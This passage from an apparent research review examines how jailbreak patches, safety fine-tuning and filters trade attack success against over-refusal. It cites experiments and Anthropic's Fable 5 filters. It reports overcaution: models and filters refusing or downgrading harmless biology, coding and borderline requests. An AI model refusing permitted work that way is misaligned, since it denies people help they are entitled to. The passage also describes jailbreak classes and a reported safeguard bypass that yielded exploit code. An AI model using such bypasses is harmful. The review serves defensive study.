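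The new rate may also be based on very few answers, because the researchers did not score replies that were empty or repeated endlessly. Each language had roughly 2,900 translated harmful prompts, but the trained Olmo model had fewer than 30 scored answers in at least one language. If that language was Amharic, three harmful answers out of 13, or six out of 26, would give a rate of 23.1%.

Judge error is another possibility. Llama Guard's mistakes with one-letter replies show that a safety classifier can label nonsense as harmful, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard may do the same with garbled Amharic. Neuwinger and colleagues had two other models recheck about 2,500 answers that Apertus and Llama gave to harmful prompts. Their agreement with the original judge was only moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.40 and 0.46. GPT-OSS-Safeguard was stricter and often counted partly compliant answers as harmful.

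With either of the other two judges, overall ASR still fell sharply from the original chat models to the versions trained with SFT and DPO. So judge error can't explain the main safety gain, but it could easily produce an odd result in one language. Unless a native speaker checks the scored answers, the Amharic figure is weak evidence that Olmo lost earlier safety training.

### Refusals can also spread and return

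A 2024 study of unlearning, which trains a model away from harmful answers, found that safety training on one kind of harm can carry over to others. A patch against one jailbreak class might therefore strengthen refusals elsewhere, or at least offset some of the damage from the ordinary conversations.

This may be because harmful examples have similar gradients. By the same reasoning as for forgetting, a training step that teaches the model to refuse one harmful request should also make it more likely to refuse others.

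In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) took five models that had lost their safety through fine-tuning on harmful examples and trained each on a single safety example. A few passes over it fully restored the models' safety without reducing their general performance, regardless of how many harmful examples they had been trained on. The researchers attribute this to the low rank of the safety gradient, which means that a few directions account for most of it. One example can therefore push the model in nearly the same direction as thousands would.

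If one example is enough, the earlier fine-tuning probably suppressed the refusals instead of erasing them, which matches the account in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. A developer may therefore be able to restore a refusal that a patch has weakened with little additional training. However, the models in this experiment had trained on harmful data, and a model that loses refusals through a patch may not recover the same way.

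Refusals can spread to borderline benign prompts in the same way, so the developer should check whether the model refuses more of these prompts after such a repair.

Work published in October 2025 found that a model overfitted to refusing can easily lose its refusals during later ordinary training, so adding more refusals doesn't make earlier safety training secure. This matters for patches with a large share of refusals, such as the past-tense mix that made Qwen2.5-7B refuse nearly all of OR-Bench's hard subset. A developer would probably try to correct such a model by training it on ordinary conversations, and could end up with one that refuses too little.

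### What happens after several updates?

Developers update their models repeatedly, so small losses of safety could add up. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on four harmless tasks in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. After each task, they measured ASR on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

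The table gives the average over the four stages and three repetitions. Before any fine-tuning, the ASR was 2.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Penalty for changed answer probabilities | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
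| Separate LoRA directions for each task | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Random selection of examples | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Examples with moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

With standard fine-tuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) for Qwen2.5 and Llama was more than ten times the starting rate. It also varied widely between stages, so the models were at times much less safe than these averages suggest. Penalising changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks, a common remedy for catastrophic forgetting, helped Qwen2.5 but did little for Llama, so methods that preserve a model's skills may not preserve its refusals.

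The most effective method was to leave out the training examples with the largest gradients. For each example, Bach and colleagues computed

G_i = ‖∇ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ₀)‖

which measures how strongly training on answer y_i would change the original weights θ₀. They first tested this on a single dataset of 15,000 general instructions, using a different fifth of it each time. The fifth with the largest gradients raised Qwen2.5's ASR from 2.1% to 18.4%. A random fifth raised it to 12.7%, and the fifth closest to the median only to 5.8%. Llama showed the same order, with rates of 15.1%, 9.8% and 4.9%.

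Many of the examples with large gradients had short answers where the chat model would have written longer ones. This resembles the evidence that training on answers the model would rarely write causes more forgetting. It suggests that the style of the ordinary conversations in a patch affects safety as well as performance on ordinary tasks. In the series of four tasks, choosing examples with moderate gradients left average task scores about the same or better but required 51% more computation.

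Some of the rise in ASR could again be measurement error. Two of the four tasks, the medical questions and reading comprehension, have short answers, and safety judges can misjudge replies from a model that has learned to answer in fragments. The method's advantage also holds on HarmBench, which includes a wider range of attacks than AdvBench. Llama's ASR there was 27.8% with standard fine-tuning and 5.0% with moderate gradients.

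A series of updates may also weaken a model without raising its ASR at first. Bach and colleagues build on earlier work describing a "safety basin", a region of weights around those of the safety-trained model. Small changes within the basin hardly affect the ASR, but safety collapses abruptly beyond its edge. To estimate the margin left after fine-tuning, the researchers moved the weights in 100 random directions and averaged the remaining safety. Qwen2.5 kept 83.4% of its original margin after training on the examples with moderate gradients and 62.2% after training on those with the largest. If patches shrink the basin similarly, a model could pass ordinary safety tests after several patches and then suddenly lose its safety after one more.

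All four updates in this experiment trained the model on ordinary tasks, so they don't show whether a new jailbreak patch undoes an older one. Mou and colleagues applied three jailbreak patches in sequence, and the attack success rate fell after each one. But that was an overall rate, which doesn't show whether the first patch still worked after the third.

An example with invented numbers shows how a falling average can hide such a loss. Suppose a model has an ASR of 30% for each of three jailbreak classes, and the first two patches each reduce the ASR for their target class to zero. The average is then 10%. A third patch reduces the ASR for the third class to zero, but the ASR for the first class rises to 15%. The average still falls, to 5%, although half the benefit of the first patch is gone.

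To detect this, a researcher has to follow each class j separately:

F_j = ASR_j after the latest patch − ASR_j immediately after patch j

A positive value means that later training has undone part of patch j. The results from Mou and colleagues and from Bach and colleagues don't include this value, so they don't show whether later jailbreak patches preserve earlier ones. A developer can measure this value by keeping the test prompts from every old patch and rerunning them after each new one.

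## Which ways of patching reduce the side effects?

Several changes to training reduce over-refusal while keeping much of a patch's protection, but researchers have tested few of them on a jailbreak class outside the training data or in more than one language. Of the two partial remedies described earlier, harmless training prompts made from refusal triggers lowered over-refusal, and LoRA preserved ordinary abilities. The best-controlled experiment on another remedy changes only the training prompts.

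### Harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks

According to the trigger account, a patch against role-play jailbreaks should also include harmless role-play prompts with helpful answers. WildJailbreak contains both kinds of prompt. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) used WildJailbreak to train the Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B chat models, with and without the harmless prompts.

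They first looked for harmful prompts that sometimes worked on the model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had three classifiers vote on every answer. The harmful rate of a prompt p is

hr(p) = (number of harmful answers to p) / 64

They dropped prompts with a rate of zero, which the model already handled, and prompts with a rate of one, which gave no safe answer to train on. That left 2,388 prompts for the 8B model and 2,488 for the 3B model. For each remaining prompt, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the training answer. They built the harmless part in a similar way, sampling four answers to each disguised harmless prompt and keeping one that wasn't a refusal.

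They then trained each model with LoRA on either the hardest half of its harmful prompts or a random half. In further runs, they alternated the same harmful prompts with an equal number of disguised harmless ones. The control runs used only plain harmless prompts. To measure ASR, they used the three classifiers to judge one answer to each WildJailbreak test prompt. They counted refusals with WildGuard. Each cell in the table gives the rate for the 8B model and then the 3B model.

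| Training prompts | ASR | Disguised harmless prompts refused | Plain harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Plain harmless (control) | 13.6% / 15.7% | 30.5% / 15.2% | 5.5% / 3.9% |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random harmful | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hardest harmful and disguised harmless | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
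| Random harmful and disguised harmless | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Training on harmful prompts alone made both models refuse most of the disguised harmless prompts. Adding disguised harmless prompts to the training mix reversed 31% to 86% of the increase in refusals. In the best case, the 8B model refused 30.0% of them, about the same as the control. But it still refused plain harmless prompts three times as often as the control, perhaps because the mix contained none. Developers may need to include both plain and disguised harmless prompts.

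Training on random harmful prompts instead of the hardest ones causes fewer needless refusals, but it also reduces ASR less. For the 8B model, training on the hardest harmful prompts alone added 6.5 points of over-refusal for every point of ASR it removed. Adding the harmless prompts lowered this ratio to 4.2, and replacing the hardest prompts with random ones lowered it further to 2.1.

Gupta and colleagues write that the mixed runs kept the ASR well below its starting level on all three of their safety tests, but their figures for the 8B model don't support this. On WildGuardMix, which has jailbreak prompts from another source, the 8B model's ASR fell only from 3.2% to 2.9% with the hardest prompts and rose to 4.4% with random ones. The 3B model's ASR on the same test fell from 6.5% to 1.8% with the hardest prompts and 3.8% with random ones.

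The third test, ClearHarm, which consists of clearly harmful requests, gives some evidence about earlier safety behaviour. In the control runs, the ASR rose from 1.1% to 8.1% for the 8B model and from 8.0% to 16.6% for the 3B model. Every run that included harmful prompts ended below 2%. This supports the idea that the ordinary conversations in a patch can weaken earlier refusals and the new refusals can offset this effect.

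The comparison is unusually clean because the runs with and without harmless prompts used the same harmful prompts and answers in the same order. However, the mixed runs used twice as many examples, and no run combined the harmful prompts with plain harmless ones, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the disguise and how much from the additional helpful answers.

### DPO on the model's own answers

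Neuwinger and colleagues added a DPO stage after SFT on their multilingual safety data. They sampled three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one from the SFT model. They also instructed the model once per prompt to refuse, so that every prompt had a refusal. GPT-OSS-120B labelled the answers.

A harmful prompt produced a training pair only if the model had both refused it and answered it harmfully. For a harmless prompt, the pair was a helpful answer and a refusal, which was forced if the model had not refused on its own. After SFT the models rarely gave harmful answers, so most harmful prompts produced no pair. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B, 91% came from harmless prompts.

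To keep DPO from making the preferred answers less likely, the researchers added a small amount of ordinary SFT on them:

loss = DPO loss − 0.2 log π(y⁺|x)

The table shows over-refusal before training, after SFT and after DPO. The matched pairs and the wrapped prompts (harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers) are both in 60 languages.

| Model | Matched pairs | Wrapped harmless prompts | OR-Bench (English) |
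|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 10.0% → 35.9% → 21.3% | 52.5% → 26.4% → 49.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 8.2% → 11.0% → 10.3% | 4.6% → 35.7% → 24.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 5.3% → 20.5% → 8.5% | 82.6% → 27.4% → 34.6% |

On the matched pairs, DPO reversed about a third of the rise in over-refusal that SFT had caused in Olmo and about nine-tenths of it in Llama. Apertus ended below its starting rate. There was almost no loss of safety, as the ASR on translated requests fell further in Olmo and Apertus and rose by only 0.3 points in Llama. MMLU scores changed by less than two points. Over-refusal was also lower after DPO than after SFT when Llama-3.3-70B was used to recheck a sample of answers from Apertus and Llama.

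The results on OR-Bench were less favourable, with DPO raising refusals by 23 points in Olmo and seven in Apertus. Some of the added refusals may be correct, since about a fifth of OR-Bench's prompts may really be harmful, but that can't account for all of Olmo's rise. The matched pairs in the test came from the same template method as the DPO training prompts, so DPO may have taught the models to recognise harmless prompts of that kind without making them better at judging others.

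The benefit of DPO may also depend on the data used in the SFT stage before it. In base Apertus-8B models, DPO reduced over-refusal in languages other than English from 13.5% to 7.7% when SFT had included general instructions, but the rate hardly changed (12.5% to 12.2%) when SFT had used only safety data. In Apertus-v1.5, the rate fell from 15.6% to 9.9% when SFT had included general instructions and rose from 10.9% to 13.2% when it had not.

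The experiment doesn't show that the on-policy data alone lowered over-refusal, because it had no DPO run with answers from another model and no second round of SFT on the same mostly harmless prompts. Any further training on that mix of prompts might have had the same effect.

### Small changes to internal activations

Another approach trains the model's internal activations directly instead of using example answers. *Just Enough Shifts* (Dabas, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a version called ACTOR, which uses a refusal direction R computed at the layer that best separates harmful from harmless prompts.

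Suppose the model refuses a prompt with hidden state a whenever R · a exceeds a threshold d. The smallest change that would stop the refusal removes a share

1 − d / (R · a)

of the hidden state's component along R. A prompt 10% above the threshold would have to lose 9% of that component, and a prompt 50% above it would have to lose 33%. When the researchers moved every prompt by the same amount instead, the model began to write nonsense.

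ACTOR approximates the right amount by making each shift proportional to the component itself:

target = a ∓ α · (component of a along R)

The sign is negative for harmless prompts and positive for harmful ones. Training then adjusts the weights of a single layer so that the hidden states point towards their targets. The method recalculates the targets before each update, so very small shifts add up.

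Dabas and colleagues trained three older chat models on harmful requests, 210 ordinary requests and 100 borderline benign prompts. They tested the models on five sets of borderline prompts and on plain harmful requests from AdvBench, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Borderline benign prompts answered | Plain harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% → 90.7% | 99.6% → 99.0% |
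| Llama 2 13B | 60.5% → 84.1% | 100% → 99.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 71.8% → 77.0% | 94.0% → 92.5% |

With only ten borderline prompts in its training data, Llama 2 7B still answered 89.7% of the borderline prompts in the tests and refused 99.0% of the harmful requests. It also improved from 76.0% to 93.7% on OKTest, the only borderline set not used in the training data. Its MMLU score barely changed, and training took four minutes on one H100 processor.

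But the method is sensitive to α. Larger values quickly made Llama 2 7B less safe, and the best value for the 13B model was about a quarter as large. The researchers report the best setting they tried for each model, so developers should probably expect somewhat worse results. Ordinary SFT on the same prompts raised the share of borderline prompts that Llama 2 7B answered to only 81.3%, but it used a learning rate 100 times as high, so better settings for SFT might narrow the gap.

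ACTOR repairs over-refusal in a finished model and isn't a jailbreak patch. A developer could apply it after a patch, but the tests don't show whether the patch would still work. It might not, because Jain and colleagues found that a model represents successful jailbreaks much like safe requests, so moving harmless prompts away from refusal might move the jailbreaks too.

### Answers that reason about the context

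Training answers for borderline prompts can explain the ambiguity and the risks as well as comply. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had language models write 15,000 training prompts that sound harmful but have a harmless reading. They kept a prompt only if at least one of four chat models refused it and another model judged it harmless. Each training answer points out the safe and unsafe readings, answers the safe one in detail, explains the possible risks, and closes with a summary and a word of caution.

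The researchers trained five base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the answers into refusals, full compliance and safe partial compliance. With FalseReject, Llama-3-8B at least partially answered 64.7% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 44.6% without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 53.3% to 77.5%. The share of safe responses to SORRY-Bench's harmful requests rose by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.9 points for Qwen. Neither model scored lower on MMLU or school mathematics.

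The effect on reasoning models was much larger. After training on general reasoning examples alone, Llama-3-8B responded safely to 17.1% of AdvBench's harmful requests. Adding the reasoning version of FalseReject raised this to 100%, and the model still helped with nearly every borderline prompt.

The scoring may exaggerate these gains. Safe partial compliance counts as a success for both kinds of prompt:

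safety score = (refusals + partial answers) / harmful prompts

helpfulness score = (full + partial answers) / harmless prompts

A model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would score 100% on both. The four-part format encourages such answers, so some users may have received a long reply full of warnings instead of a refusal. That is still an improvement, but separate rates for full and partial answers would show how large it is.

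Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training on FalseReject made models easier to jailbreak, using 200 harmful requests and attack methods that were not in the training data. The attack success rate fell slightly in every comparison. For Qwen2.5-7B it fell by 2.5 to 6 percentage points but remained between 27.5% and 84.5%, depending on the attack. FalseReject therefore doesn't replace a patch, but it could supply the harmless examples for one. Nobody appears to have tried this on a chat model that has already had safety training.

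### Staying close to the original model

If side effects come from changing the model too much, a developer can try to limit the change. An early attempt is SafePatching, which Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, introduced. It trains one temporary copy of the model away from harmful answers and another to stop refusing. Subtracting the original weights θ from each copy gives two sets of changes, P₁ and P₂. The method then keeps only 30% of the entries in each set and adds them to the original:

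θ_new = θ + (a P₁ + b P₂) / 0.3

Here a and b control the trade-off between reducing harmful answers and reducing refusals. Dividing by 0.3 compensates for the missing entries. Where possible, the method keeps entries that matter a lot to one set and little to the other.

In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average ASR over four jailbreak methods fell from 21.0% to 7.5% on held-out requests, as judged by a trained classifier. The change in over-refusal is less certain. Zhao and colleagues give the new refusal rate on XSTest as 3.33% in one table and 7.60% in another, compared with 8.00% before. Only 7.60% corresponds to a whole number of the 250 questions (19, down from 20), so the improvement may have been a single question. The Mistral-7B results are better evidence. Its average ASR fell from 69.5% to 15.5%, and its XSTest refusal rate fell from 14.0% to 5.2%.

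They also patched Llama 2 against three harmful topics in turn. Averaged over the three stages, harmful answers fell from 24.8% to 8.4% and XSTest refusals from 8.0% to 4.3%. These averages could hide the loss of an earlier patch, as in Mou and colleagues' series of patches.

Three of the methods compared with SafePatching train the model away from harmful answers while penalising KL divergence from the original model on general questions. SafePatching has no explicit penalty for such drift. The three methods still made Llama 2 refuse more of XSTest's harmless questions, with rates between 18.8% and 35.2%, and two of them made Mistral refuse every one. A likely reason is that the penalty covered questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which rarely sound dangerous. It could keep the model's answers to those questions close to the original's without preventing refusals of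 harmless prompts that do sound dangerous. There were no runs without the penalty, so it may still have prevented worse side effects.

A small forum experiment from 2026 applied a penalty to the refusals themselves. It patched Qwen2.5-1.5B against a jailbreak that presents a harmful request as research for a work of fiction. The model usually refused the same requests when they came without the wrapper. Training therefore pulled the hidden state f for each wrapped request towards the one for the plain request:

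loss = ‖f(wrapped) − f(plain)‖² + λ · drift

The drift term, weighted by λ, is the KL divergence between the original and patched models' predictions on the plain request. Without it, the model treated every request as the same coding exercise. With λ at 1 or 8, the model stayed stable but the patch had little effect. At 1/8, refusals of 50 held-out wrapped requests rose from about 20% to just under 90%. At 1/64, the patch generalised best to a second fictional wrapper that was not in the training data, but the model also began to refuse fewer plain harmful requests.

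Refusals on XSTest did not seem to rise with this method at λ = 1/8, whereas ordinary SFT on the model's own refusals raised them from 58% to 72%. There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- **The refusal count.** It relied on keywords, and 58% is a very high starting rate. When Zhang and colleagues tested the larger Qwen2.5-7B on XSTest with a judge model, they found 8.8%.
- **The harmless prompts.** None of them had the fictional wrapper, so a model that refused every request about fiction could have passed.
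- **The comparison.** The SFT data contained no harmless examples, which any sensible patch would include.

### Adjusting refusals after training

All these remedies fix the balance between safety and helpfulness during training. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) proposes a way to change it later. During training, every answer begins with a special marker, one for refusals and another for helpful answers. When the model is in use, the developer can make it refuse only if

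P(refusal marker | x) > τ

Changing the threshold τ requires no retraining, and a higher τ produces fewer refusals. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method controls refusals in general and doesn't directly address false ones.

In the bell-curve model from the discussion of languages, where the averages for harmless and harmful prompts are two standard deviations apart, a looser threshold could cut refusals of harmless prompts from 50% to 15.9%. But refusals of harmful prompts would also fall, from 97.7% to 84.1%. Avoiding that loss requires a wider separation between the two groups, and changing the threshold doesn't widen it.

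An adjustable threshold could still be useful after a patch. For example, if over-refusal rose mainly in Swahili, a developer could in principle set a different threshold for that language. One risk is that the decision to refuse depends on the very start of the answer, which is the weakness behind shallow safety alignment.

### How do the tests compare?

The remedies can't be ranked fairly by their reported gains, because the experiments started from different models and addressed different questions. ACTOR started from chat models that already refused too much, FalseReject from base models, and SafePatching from chat models that were still vulnerable to jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues controlled the training data most carefully, and Neuwinger and colleagues tested the most languages.

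On present evidence, the most sensible approach is first to add harmless prompts in the same form as the jailbreak to the fine-tuning data, then to check whether DPO on the model's own answers reduces the remaining over-refusal. No published experiment appears to have tested this combination against a single jailbreak class.

The table shows what the tests covered. It leaves out refusal tokens because nobody appears to have tested them as part of a jailbreak patch.

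| Remedy | Harmless prompts in jailbreak form | Jailbreak class absent from training | More than one language | Earlier safety behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmless prompts | Yes | No, only prompts from another source | No | Yes, clearly harmful requests |
| DPO on the model's own answers | Yes | No, training included wrapped prompts | Yes, 60 | Yes, including toxic text |
| ACTOR | No | No jailbreaks tested | No | Yes, plain harmful requests |
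| FalseReject | No | Yes, several attack methods | No | No, it started from base models |
| SafePatching | No | Partly: no wrappers in training, but the tested attacks helped select the requests | No | Only averages over three patches |
| Drift penalty (forum experiment) | No | Only a similar fictional wrapper | No | Yes, plain harmful requests |

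## Do filters and deployed models show the same costs?

The remedies so far all retrain the main model. A developer can instead train an input filter, a separate classifier that checks each request before the main model answers it. A filter can't damage the main model's mathematical ability or existing refusals, because that model's weights don't change. It can still cause over-refusal by blocking harmless requests, and training it on a new jailbreak class may make it miss an older one.

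### A filter trained on six kinds of jailbreak

Peng and colleagues tested this approach in 2024 on models that are now several generations old. They defended GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B against six jailbreak strategies, including many-shot prompts, encoded requests and conversations that approach a harmful topic step by step. Their main result uses just one successful example of each strategy, plus the variants that a language model wrote from it. They compared five defences:

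- search patterns that match the text of known jailbreaks
- a fine-tuned version of Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter
- a simple classifier that works on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's content
- the original Llama Guard 2, shown the five known jailbreaks most similar to each new prompt
- an extra instruction, added to the user's prompt, that reminds the main model of its principles

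The fine-tuned filter worked best. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, it cut the ASR more than 240-fold on new attacks of the known forms and more than 15-fold on altered forms that were not in its training data. Adding the variants to the observed examples in the filter's training data lowered the average ASR over both kinds of attack from 12% to about 1.3%. The search patterns also did well on known forms but lost more of their effect on altered ones, as one would expect of a method that matches wording.

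All five defences raised refusals of ordinary requests, and the fine-tuned filter raised them least. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. After training the filter, they set the threshold above which it blocks a prompt so that the system refused the same share of requests in the training data as before. The refusal rate on those requests was therefore unchanged by design, and the test on new WildChat requests shows only whether refusals also stayed level for other prompts from the same source.

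That is a fair way to compare filters, since any filter can block more attacks by blocking more of everything. But the training data also included harmless WildChat prompts, so the filter had learned what ordinary requests in that collection look like. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the good result. Two moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, so it probably contains few borderline benign prompts, and a filter could block many chemistry students' questions and still do well on this test.

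The filter also can't learn from a jailbreak until someone has succeeded with it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding afterwards may not be enough when a single harmful answer could cause great damage. A developer worried about such cases has to block doubtful requests in advance, and many of those will be harmless.

### Fable 5 and the safety margin

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to block doubtful requests in advance. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners. To make the model safe enough for everyone else, Anthropic added cybersecurity and biology filters that check both the user's request and the model's output. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a request that triggers the cybersecurity filter goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8.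 The user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a test that counts only refusals would miss this side effect.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the filters to trigger on some requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because the requests that a weak jailbreak gets past the filter often fall within the margin and are unlikely to do much harm.

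Complaints began almost at once. In a statement that June, Anthropic wrote of the safeguards that "many users have complained that they are overly broad". *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, noted that examples of the filters triggering were spreading online and that the filters seemed quite sensitive. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

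Anthropic's early data, which Interconnects quoted, showed no fallback to the weaker model in more than 95% of sessions. The complaints could still be accurate. If 4% of sessions involved biology and the filter triggered in all of them, 96% of sessions would have no fallback, but a biology teacher would never get an answer from the better model. This is close to what happened, since Anthropic later confirmed that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

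### A filter patch against one reported jailbreak

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

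The company then trained a new filter aimed at the reported behaviour. The filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic said that, as a side effect, the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

This is a rare public example of a developer patching a single jailbreak in a current frontier system and acknowledging the side effects for ordinary users. It shows that over-refusal can increase even when the model's weights are unchanged. But Anthropic didn't say how large the increase was, so we can't compare it with the effect of fine-tuning the main model.

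The affected requests were clearly benign by Anthropic's own standards. Shortly afterwards, the company published a list that sorts cybersecurity tasks into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, where dual use means that both attackers and defenders could benefit. Debugging and secure coding are in the benign group, which the filters aren't meant to block. Fable 5 is supposed to help with many low-risk dual-use tasks, but the filters still block a large fraction of those to avoid missing more dangerous ones.

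The patch may also have prevented little harm. When Anthropic tested other models, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the jailbreak because it wanted the controls lifted. But if its tests are right, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, and the patch mostly hindered programmers. In the traffic calculation for the past-tense patch, this would mean many extra refusals for each attack that mattered.

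The company's proposed severity scale would help developers make this judgement before they patch. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, whatever its other scores. The scale measures only the harm a jailbreak could do, so a developer would still need to estimate how many harmless requests a patch would block.

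### Retraining the biology filter

In August Anthropic changed the biology filter, which is a constitutional classifier. Such filters are trained on data generated from a constitution, a set of written rules about which requests to block and which to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked a range of experts for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the filter.

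In Anthropic's tests, the new filter reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, and the company expected users to see far fewer of them when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. This remedy resembles the one that worked for fine-tuning, where training on harmless prompts similar to harmful ones reduced over-refusal. However, the filter still blocked work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, The Next Web). Anthropic doesn't count these blocks as mistakes because they are intentional, but a vaccine researcher might consider them mistakes.

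The 85% figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the filter now misses more dangerous requests. In a made-up example, the old filter causes 100 fallbacks, 90 on harmless requests and ten on dangerous ones, and the new filter causes 15. If those 15 include all ten dangerous requests, the other five are harmless, and false positives have fallen by 94%. If they include only five dangerous requests, the other ten are harmless, so false positives have fallen by 89%, but half of the dangerous requests now get through.

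Anthropic checked that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it did not publish a rate. It says the filter became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. That is plausible given the new training data, but some of the improvement could also have come from a smaller safety margin, which any developer can achieve by moving a threshold.

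Later versions kept the same design. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though the filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. The November release, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), again has one model with two levels of safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for the less restricted version. Whether the model answers a request therefore depends partly on who is asking, which may be the only solution where a researcher and an attacker would ask the same question.

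### Refusal rates in a system card

The system cards that developers publish with new models also give refusal rates for the main model without its filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, released on June 30, compares six models on harmful requests and on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. In each cell, the first figure is for the model without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The second is for the model with the system prompt it gets on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, where the two Mythos models aren't available.

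| Model | Harmful requests answered safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% / 98.29% | 0.40% / 0.99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% / 98.79% | 0.35% / 0.55% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% / 98.51% | 0.01% / 0.49% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% / – | 0.03% / – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.86% / – | 0.01% / – |

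These over-refusal rates are much lower than those of the small open models in the fine-tuning experiments, though the prompts differ and may be easier. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, which followed in July, also had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Fable 5 refused just 0.01% of the harmless requests without a system prompt, yet it was the model whose users complained. The table leaves out the filters, so it can't reflect what those users experienced. If a filter blocks a share b of harmless requests, and the model refuses a share m of the rest, users lose

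b + (1 − b) m

If the model itself refuses 0.01% of harmless requests (m), adding a filter that blocks 1% of them would raise the total to 1.01%, about a hundred times the model's own rate.

Comparing the two settings is more informative about side effects because the weights are the same in both. The Claude.ai instructions, which include safety guidance, made all four models that have them safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. For Sonnet 5, safe answers rose by 2.55 percentage points and over-refusal by 0.95, or 0.37 points of over-refusal for each point of safety. The ratio was about 0.15 for Opus 4.8 and 1.0 for Sonnet 4.6. The instructions cover much besides safety, so they may have affected refusals in other ways. Still, the side effects of extra caution evidently vary a great deal between models, as they did when Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models similar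 safety training.

Anthropic pools the results for the seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian), which could easily hide a problem in one of them. If Sonnet 5 refused 3% of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.19% in each of the other languages, the overall rate would still be 0.59%, assuming equal numbers of prompts in each language. The test also leaves out languages such as Swahili and Estonian, where Olmo's over-refusal rose most.

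### More caution in some areas and less in others

Without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave slightly fewer safe answers to harmful requests than Sonnet 4.6 and refused slightly more harmless ones. If it had simply become more cautious, it would have given more safe answers to harmful requests.

The two changes involved different topics. The additional unsafe answers mostly concerned illegal drugs, where advice meant to reduce harm sometimes included specific doses. The additional refusals were concentrated on explosives, including questions about safety procedures and regulations. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of political prompts, a lower rate than either Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

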